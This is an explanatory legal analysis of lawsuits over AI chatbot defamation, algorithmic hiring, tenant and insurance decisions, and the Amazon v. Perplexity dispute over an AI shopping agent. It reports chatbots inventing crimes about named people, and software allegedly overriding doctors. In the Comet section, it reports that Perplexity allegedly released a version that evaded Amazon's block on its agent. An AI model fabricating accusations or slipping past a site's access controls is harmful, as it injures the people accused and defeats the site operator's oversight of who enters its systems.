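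The part about warnings has caused more disagreement. AEI, a US think tank, considers it a useful incentive for companies to be open about their products' faults. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had argued the opposite, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but" and then repeats the story.

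The gossip comparison is useful but limited. A person who spreads an accusation does not normally escape liability by adding that it may be untrue, because listeners often believe it anyway. A business can also defend a warning in a chat as part of its bargain with the customer, but a person the chatbot accuses of theft never saw the warning and got nothing in return. In that person's case, the warning can matter only through its effect on the reader. Cason's ruling is easier to accept on that basis because Riehl doubted the answer. It would be much harder to justify if an employer had read the same warning, believed the accusation and turned Walters down for a job. Tedone expects warnings to lose some of their force as AI becomes more accurate and people check its answers less.

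### Starbuck v. Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has stronger allegations than Walters had, though he has not yet had to prove them. In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. He complained on X and exchanged emails with a Google employee, who wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

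Starbuck's lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI systems produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault, a shooting and participation in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says they are all invented, and Google has not claimed that any is true. When he sued, a Google spokesperson said his complaints mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). All 22 statements, however, date from 2025. Starbuck is asking for $15 million. He earlier sued Meta over similar statements by its chatbot but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

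Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that an AI system's output can be defamatory. Adams denied the motion on 24 July 2026.

Starbuck's evidence of publication came largely from the chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's AI stated that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the system a habitual liar and then rely on its count. Adams replied that she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour, and that the system might track its users and have counted them correctly. Two people had also approached Starbuck about what Google's AI had told them, one about assault accusations and the other about the Capitol attack.

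Starbuck relied on the same kind of evidence to allege actual malice. His complaint alleges that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to harm people Google's executives disagreed with politically. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule out that the system could understand its own design and had described it accurately.

The chatbot's statements about itself are very weak evidence. A chatbot generates a plausible answer about its motives in the same way as it generates one about a person's criminal record. This one could not have counted the users who received a particular falsehood unless Google had connected it to its usage records, and its training would not have given it reliable information about why its developers made it as they did. It may have invented the figure of 2,843,917, as it did the shooting. Adams did not find that either statement was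 true. Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable, a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require. She expected both sides to investigate the statements in discovery, where Starbuck can request Google's logs and question the people who worked on the system.

The two letters to the legal department are better evidence. They arrived before all 22 statements, so if they described the same accusations and reached the people who could have stopped the statements, Google went on publishing accusations it had reason to believe were false. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know what was in them, but she accepted that this was possible.

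Google relied on *Walters* to argue that its warnings to users protected it, but Adams distinguished that case because Cason had decided it after discovery. The complaint against Google did not mention any warning, and Adams refused to assume what a warning said, how prominent it was or whether readers of the 22 statements had seen it. She also noted that Delaware law does not require a reader to have actually believed the statement, so Google cannot use one of the arguments that helped OpenAI. It may still argue that no reasonable reader would have believed the statement.

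*Walters* is also a reason not to read much into Adams's ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports that Cason refused to dismiss that case too, without giving detailed reasons. More than a year later, she ruled for OpenAI.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have the strongest US claim because it can point to customers who left. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed a number of cancelled contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued Wolf River.

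Wolf River sued Google in a state court in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025 after reading the accusations, even though Wolf River's chief executive told the customer they were false. The complaint also alleges that none of the several sources Google's AI Overview cited contained the accusation. Wolf River put its loss for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

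The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, considers the case much stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, so it would probably have to prove only negligence, and it has evidence of lost business. A customer who cancels a $150,000 contract has also shown fairly clearly that they took the statement seriously, which answers the objection that defeated Walters's claim.

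So far the courts have decided only which court should hear the case. Google had it moved to a federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline, which started when it received a letter with the $24.7 million figure. No judge has ruled on whether the overview was defamatory, whether Google was negligent or how much of the lost business was due to the overview. That last question may be hard to answer, because customers also cancel solar contracts for other reasons.

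### Why Section 230 is doubtful

American search engines and social networks normally defeat defamation claims with Section 230, which bars courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of other people's content. Unlike the EU's hosting rules, it protects a service even after someone complains about the content. If Section 230 covered AI-generated text, Starbuck's letters to Google would be irrelevant and Wolf River would probably lose.

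The protection does not cover a service that is itself responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court explained that a website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but loses it if it removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because the website has then created the libel. An AI Overview that turns a law firm's warning about one company into an accusation against another seems closer to removing the "not" than to correcting the spelling.

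An AI company would reply that its model learned everything from text that other people wrote, that the user's question prompted the answer and that an overview is only a more readable form of search result. Courts have accepted a similar argument for algorithms that choose which posts to show, as in *Force v. Facebook*, but those algorithms don't change the posts' wording. At the US Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI-generated content goes beyond choosing and analysing what others have written, and that Section 230 would not protect it. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

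The companies' argument is strongest when an overview faithfully repeats a false accusation from one page. A judge might compare that overview to a search snippet, even if the AI changed the wording. The argument is weakest in the cases that have reached the courts, where claimants say the accusation appears in no source.

No court had to decide in *Walters* or *Starbuck* whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text. OpenAI won *Walters* on the elements of defamation. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments in *Starbuck*, though it could still do so later. The companies may have good reason to be cautious, because an appeals court ruling that Section 230 does not cover such text would help many other claimants.

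### What warnings and complaints have changed so far

| Case | Warning to readers | Complaint to the company | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | None in the text beyond an "AI" label | Letter and online form, before the claim | Interim order against Google, which announced an appeal |
| *Walters* | Repeated, to a reader who already knew of the errors | No request for a retraction | OpenAI won |
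| *Starbuck* | Left for later | Posts on X and two letters, before the 22 statements | Motion to dismiss refused |
| *Wolf River* | No ruling | No ruling | Back in Minnesota state court |

Warnings have helped a provider win only in *Walters*, where the reader did not need them. A warning can change what a statement means to a reader. In a country that requires proof of fault, it can also be evidence that the company took care. In Germany, an order to stop a false statement does not depend on care, so a warning could help only by changing the statement's meaning, and a label such as "AI overview" did not do that.

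A complaint can matter more than a warning because it can tell the company that its model is making a particular false accusation against a particular person. Judge Cason held that a company is not negligent merely because it knows its model sometimes makes mistakes. But if the company does nothing after a specific complaint, it can no longer argue that the error was unforeseeable. The Munich judges would perhaps require a complaint before a provider has to check anything, and Starbuck needs the letters to show that Google knew.

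It is less clear whether a complaint about one false statement also covers later, different ones. Suppose Starbuck's letters complained about the Capitol attack and the system then invented a shooting. Google did not know that the shooting story was false, since the system had not yet produced it. Starbuck would say that a company is reckless if it knows its system keeps inventing crimes about one man and lets it continue. Google would say that this is Walters's argument on a smaller scale. Starbuck has the stronger argument, because a company can take precautions for one name that it could not take for everyone, such as requiring the system to find a source before it mentions a crime. Blocking every answer about the person is a cruder precaution. It would stop the false statements, but it would also hide true ones that politicians and dishonest businesses would be glad to have removed.

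## Automated decisions about applicants, tenants and patients

Unlike Starbuck and Wolf River, who could read what Google's AI had written about them, people who apply for a job, a flat or insurance cover for medical care seldom see how software rated them, and may not know that it did. They usually have no false statement to complain about and no evidence of anyone's motives. US anti-discrimination law lets some of them sue over disparate impact, the unequal effect of a rule on a protected group. The leading case on AI, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in a California federal court in February 2023. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates.

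### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose software sorts 400 job applications, 200 from people under 40 and 200 from people aged 40 or over. It passes 60 of the younger applicants to a recruiter, a selection rate of 30 percent, and 36 of the older ones, a rate of 18 percent. The older group's rate is 60 percent of the younger group's. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The software would have had to pass at least 48 older applicants to meet the rule.

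The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnic origin, not for age, and courts treat it only as a rule of thumb. If three of ten applicants succeeded in one group and two of ten in another, the result would fail the rule, although one different decision would remove the gap. With a million applicants in each group, success rates of 30 and 27 percent would satisfy the rule, although chance could hardly explain a difference of 30,000 people. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one among the 400 applicants less than one time in 100.

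Even then, the software may not have caused the gap. Suppose the 400 people applied for two different jobs:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 passed (50%) | 20 of 40 passed (50%) |
| Software job | 10 of 100 passed (10%) | 16 of 160 passed (10%) |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 passed (30%) | 36 of 200 passed (18%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the software treated the two age groups alike for each job. The older applicants did worse overall because more of them applied for the job that was harder to get.

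A plaintiff must therefore show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. The defendant can still try to justify the practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other characteristics, an employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, accepts an easier justification, that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

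### How Workday came to be sued as an "agent"

Derek Mobley sued the recruitment software vendor Workday, but none of the employers that he says rejected him. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He claims that Workday's screening tools learned from biased data and put Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

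The federal statutes he relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and do not mention software vendors. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint on 19 January 2024. Duane Morris' *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024) explains that he had said little about his applications beyond that he had made them and received no offers. He had called Workday an employment agency, and argued that it was an "agent" or "indirect employer" only after Workday asked the judge to dismiss the case. Lin let him amend the complaint to develop those theories.

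Lin rejected the employment agency theory for good on 12 July 2024, even though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported it. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC compared screening software to tax software, which can count as a tax preparer if it gives more than mechanical help. Lin held that an employment agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, before he had any contact with Workday.

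His agent theory survived. Title VII, the ADEA and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. On this theory the legal agent is Workday, a company, so it doesn't matter that software cannot be a legal agent.

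Workday had argued that it exercised no such function, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Lin found Mobley's allegations sufficient to survive a motion to dismiss. Mobley alleged that Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates, and that the rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggested no person had read his application.

Workday also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, held that employees could not sue individual supervisors as agents of their employer. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, but she also explained why she disagreed with it. The appeals court had wanted to spare individuals with limited resources, and it expected employers to discipline supervisors who broke the law. She reasoned that these concerns did not apply to Workday, a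 large company whose customers do not closely control its tools.

Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and employers buy it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, nobody could be held responsible for the vendor's discrimination.

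The judge identified a real gap, but it concerns intentional discrimination, and she dismissed Mobley's claims of that kind because he had alleged at most that Workday knew of its tools' effects. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing anything about a tool's design. The practical argument for suing the vendor is stronger in Mobley's case. Each employer holds data on its own applicants, and if 100 employers each rejected him once, he would have 100 weak cases against them instead of one against the vendor.

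Lin found his disparate impact claim plausible. She compared his 100 rejections to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants who shared his characteristics. The comparison was generous to Mobley, because those applicants would have had different CVs, while any weakness in his would have counted against him each time. His allegation that he was qualified was enough for the claim to proceed, but he would need much better evidence at trial.

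### A tool that sorts and a tool that recommends

Lin also explained when a vendor is not an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet has not taken part in the decision. An email provider does not become an agent by delivering the rejections either. She treated Workday differently because its tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

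Common-law agency requires the principal to control the agent, yet Lin gave the customers' lack of close control as a reason to hold Workday liable. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that a principal needs only the right to control, even if it seldom uses it. Employers have that right because they can override Workday's results, reconfigure its features or end the contract. But spreadsheet users can do the same, so this kind of control cannot distinguish a legal agent from an ordinary supplier. Lin's distinction depends on the function the employer delegates. A higher court that insisted on the common-law definition might find that Workday's customers control too little of its work to make it their agent.

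Chang considers recommendations the hard case. In Chang's view, the vendor has in effect made the decision if recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations, but it is not an agent if they treat the rating as one consideration among several. Lin's later orders define Mobley's theory more broadly, so that a low rating that reaches the employer is enough even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself.

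| What happens | Is the vendor an agent? |
|---|---|
| Software removes everyone without the nursing licence the employer requires | No, because the employer chose the rule |
| Software rates applicants by its own model and rejects those with low ratings | Yes |
| Software rates applicants, and the recruiter opens only the best-rated applications | Yes |
| Software rates applicants, and the recruiter reads every application and often disagrees | Probably on Lin's reasoning, but not on Chang's |

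Chang's test fits the idea of delegation better, because a recruiter who reads everything has not handed over the decision. But it is much harder to apply to thousands of employers, since each recruiter's habits would matter. Workday now relies on this point to argue that the applicants cannot sue together.

Neither approach covers a company that only publishes a model for anyone to download. Chang reasons that an employer that runs the model itself has not asked the publisher to act on the employer's behalf.

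### A nationwide group of older applicants

The ADEA lets people in a similar position opt in to a single suit, called a collective action. On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). By then four more applicants over 40 had joined him, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost as many rejections.

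The group covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. The order excludes anyone ruled out solely by an employer's own criteria.

Workday said that nobody belonged to this group because its software makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to its website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" (ML is machine learning). One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with the job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also objected that employers can turn its features off and that their effects would vary between employers. Lin replied that the group included only applicants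 to employers that had turned the features on, and that whether one system disadvantaged older people was a question common to the whole group.

She also rejected the argument that the group was too large. Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in the period. That figure covers applications from people of all ages, whether or not AI had rated them. Chang calls the group potentially the largest ever certified, but by November 2026 just over 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

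Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that represents employers, criticised Lin for giving more weight to Mobley's description of the software than to Workday's evidence. She did give it more weight, but the Ninth Circuit requires little more than plausible allegations at this stage. The only consequence of her ruling is that other applicants receive notice of the suit. After the parties exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the group under a stricter standard.

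In July 2025 Lin added applicants rated by features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired in 2024. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but Lin left that argument for the later stage. In December 2025 she approved a plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Whether the age law protects applicants

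Workday then challenged the legal basis of the age claim. The relevant provision of the ADEA forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of job opportunities because of age. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had read this as allowing only existing employees to sue for disparate impact. Congress added applicants to the matching provision of Title VII in 1972 but never to the ADEA's.

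The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large organisation for older Americans, supported the applicants. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports its argument that applicants are plainly individuals. The Foundation also cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 ruling in which the US Supreme Court established disparate impact under Title VII, because the Court was interpreting the same words.

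On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled for the applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday had relied on Congress's failure to pass amendments that would have covered applicants, and that Lin thought the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Workday also challenged a 2017 decision from the same district that favoured applicants. It argued that the judge had deferred to the EEOC's view of the statute, which courts may no longer do since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. Lin replied that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference, and that courts may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

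Both readings are plausible. The two appeals courts that disagree with Lin are higher than hers, but their rulings do not bind her. On 27 March Workday asked for permission to take the question to the Ninth Circuit before the rest of the case was finished. If an appeals court agrees with Workday, the nationwide age group will lose its claim, whatever the evidence about the software shows.

California law may give some applicants another basis for suing Workday. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed, including claims by people who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability under the Act does not depend on its customers' liability.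 The California Supreme Court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring.

California regulations that took effect in October 2025 also define an agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated decision system. The agreement between Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence that the theory is sound than Chang suggests, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and a plaintiff's lawyers naturally adopt a theory that helps their client.

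### The evidence about Workday's tools

The applicants now want to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reported part of this request. People who fit a class definition generally belong without having to join, so the number of claimants would grow from thousands to millions. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

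According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides which to turn on. For most of the 15,000 people who joined the lawsuit, Workday says, there is no evidence that its AI rated them. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

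Those gaps are serious for the applicants, who have to prove their case, but they do not show that the software is fair. A ruling on 29 May 2026 helps explain why the evidence is thin. Maatman and colleagues report that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand it from them. Some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday for it.

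A year earlier, Lin had expected these problems to be manageable. She noted that Workday's contracts allowed it to disclose applicant data under a court order, and suggested that graduation years could be used in place of missing ages. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

Workday's most interesting argument is that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This counts against an applicant who blames the software for every rejection. But it is little evidence about disparate impact either way, because most applicants of every age are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at employers with the features on to the gap at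 similar employers with them off. That would also reduce the problem in the two-job example, where a difference in which jobs people applied for looked like discrimination.

After nearly four years, the trial court has accepted Mobley's theory as legally valid, but no judge or jury has found that Workday was in fact its customers' agent, that its tools favoured younger applicants or that they kept Mobley from getting a job.

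### Why private suits continue without the government

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 but has since withdrawn from such cases. It removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to make disparate impact enforcement a low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported Lin's order on the age group three weeks later.

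In September 2025 the EEOC told staff to close all disparate impact investigations. One of them concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said that the company's quotas left no time for toilet breaks and so burdened women more than men. She sued the EEOC to make it reopen the investigation. According to Maatman and colleagues, a federal judge dismissed her suit in November 2025 because courts do not order the government to investigate more cases. The judge pointed out that she could sue Amazon herself.

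Private suits remain possible because an executive order can direct agencies but cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and individuals can sue after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving a right-to-sue letter. Law360 reports that New York and New Jersey recently created their own protections. Chang argues that withdrawing the guidance does not weaken Mobley's agent theory, because the theory rests on statutory text and common law.

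Claimants still lose the benefit of the EEOC's power to demand an employer's records while it investigates, before anyone has filed a lawsuit. A private applicant normally has to persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before getting those records, and Mobley needed two attempts to do that.

### A fixed age limit

The EEOC had a much easier case against iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A rejected applicant applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to settle, so no court ruled on the claim.

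The iTutorGroup case is a real instance of Lin's spreadsheet example. The employer chose the rule, so it was the right defendant, and the EEOC could allege deliberate discrimination without comparing selection rates. Seyfarth Shaw says the EEOC had never sued over an employer's use of AI before the 2025 executive order, which is consistent with treating iTutorGroup's software as an ordinary filter. The case offers little guidance for employers whose software derives its own criteria.

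### A score for tenants

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, in a Massachusetts federal court, resembles *Mobley* more closely because the plaintiffs sued the company that sold the tenant scores. Black and Hispanic renters alleged that SafeRent's scores relied heavily on credit history and ignored the housing vouchers that would pay much of their rent. SafeRent argued that landlords decided whom to accept. In July 2023 the judge let the disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act go forward.

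The plaintiffs did not need to show that SafeRent was the landlords' agent, because the Fair Housing Act's ban on making housing unavailable for discriminatory reasons is not limited to landlords. Mobley, by contrast, had to show that Workday fit the definition of an employer. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting liability and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score. The settlement, which a judge approved in November 2024, left open whether the old score was discriminatory.

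### Hiring scores as credit reports

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, job applicants sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law rather than discrimination law. According to HR Dive, they allege that Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified outside sources, without their knowledge or consent, and ranked applicants by "likelihood of success". Under the federal Act, companies that compile reports on people for employers must follow rules on accuracy and let those people see and dispute what the reports contain. Employers must tell applicants about the report and get their permission.

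Chang thinks the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations to recruiters, which makes it harder to call Eightfold the employers' agent. The claim also avoids the evidence problems in *Mobley*, because applicants do not have to show that the ranking treated any group worse. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for a wilful violation, without proof of financial loss.

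The main legal question is whether a ranking is a report the Act covers. Eightfold could argue that it only processes information on an employer's behalf, but that would be hard to maintain if it added its own material about the applicants. The case was still under way in March 2026, according to HR Dive. A win for the applicants would give people a way to find and correct errors in their files, but would not stop an employer from using a biased ranking based on accurate facts.

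### Algorithms and denied care

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* rely on contract law. They are patients and the families of patients who had UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that replaces the federal health programme for older Americans. They allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to override doctors and cut off payment. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions.

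In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims. Federal Medicare law displaces state law on how these plans decide coverage, so the families could not pursue claims such as insurance bad faith. The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that its clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on whether Medicare should have paid. The judge also excused the families from completing Medicare's appeals process before suing.

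The families therefore have to prove that nH Predict, not the clinical staff, made the decisions, but not that it is inaccurate or biased. An insurer could avoid this claim in future by rewriting its documents to allow automated decisions, though Medicare's rules limit how far it may go. If UnitedHealth shows that a doctor approved each denial, the outcome will depend on whether the doctor made a real decision or simply accepted the program's estimate, the same question Chang would ask about a recruiter.

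## Who performs the act when an AI agent uses a computer or joins a call

Some laws punish a particular act, such as entering a computer without permission or listening in on a telephone call, so a claimant has to prove who did it. This is difficult with AI agents because the user sets the task, the software carries it out, and the company that made the software often runs the model that chooses each step. In the chatbot cases, companies lost when judges treated the software's words as the company's own. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the maker of a shopping assistant won an appeal because the judges treated the software as the user's tool.

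### How the Comet assistant shops

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith's Ninth Circuit opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (4 August 2026) describes how the browser and the agent work together.

Suppose a user logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a cheap kettle. The browser requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon's servers send it to the user's computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step, perhaps typing "kettle" into the search box, and send back an instruction. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, which then requests another page from Amazon. This cycle repeats until the Assistant finishes the task.

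Perplexity's servers therefore see the page and choose the steps, but they do not contact Amazon. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert accepted there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". According to the same article, Perplexity says the Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account by itself and needs the user's authorisation to buy anything. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Perplexity also says it encrypts the screenshots and deletes them within 30 days.

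### Amazon's lawsuit and the injunction

Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet browser to disclose in its user-agent string when its AI agent was active. A user-agent string is the short text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. The disclosure would have let Amazon block the agent, and Perplexity chose not to make it. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to evade the barrier.

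In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of hiding the Assistant and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet did not let customers add products to existing deliveries. Amazon had launched its own AI agents that year, so it had commercial as well as security reasons to object.

In November 2025 Amazon sued under two computer-access laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is similar, but also covers causing someone else's computer to be accessed.

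Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, after indicating the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet "accesses with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The hours Amazon's employees spent detecting and blocking Comet helped meet the $5,000 requirement. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems, and from using any accounts for that purpose, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while Perplexity appealed.

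Chesney focused on whose permission mattered and said little about who had entered Amazon's computers. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy recalls calling her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents.

### Safari, a postman and a key

On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity also argued that software has no intentions, so any intention to enter was the user's.

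Amazon answered that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers. It quoted Perplexity's statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon also argued that a person who posts a bomb cannot blame the postman. Perplexity objected that this treated its users as mere deliverymen.

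At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to the financial website Stockopedia.

Each of these comparisons leaves out something important. A postman doesn't know what is in the parcel, but Comet's users ask for the shopping and receive it. Safari fills in details the user has saved but does not choose what to buy. Tung's key fits a service that logs in from its own computers better than it fits Comet. A closer comparison is a shopper who wears a camera and an earpiece while somebody elsewhere says where to go and what to pick up. The shopper has entered the shop, although the adviser may have chosen everything in the basket. Even this understates Perplexity's part, because the user may be doing something else while the browser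 moves from page to page.

### Why the judges said the user had entered

The three judges first ruled out the software as the party that accessed the computer. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and that word covers individuals and companies. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This agrees with the view in agency law that a program is an instrument of the person using it.

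Perplexity is a company and therefore a legal person, so it could still be the person who had used the tool. The judges defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but Smith held that those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, which the user had done with the Assistant's help.

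The judges relied on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) for the technical facts. The digital rights group filed the brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. It explained that only the browser communicates with a website's server.

It is harder to show that Comet is the user's tool than that it is a tool. A person holding a hammer both decides what to hit and swings it, whereas Comet's user decides on the goal and Perplexity's servers decide on the movements. The opinion gives little reason, beyond the route the data takes, for attributing the act to the user rather than to Perplexity. That route is a sensible guide if the law is about entering a computer, but it does not show who controlled what happened after the browser got in.

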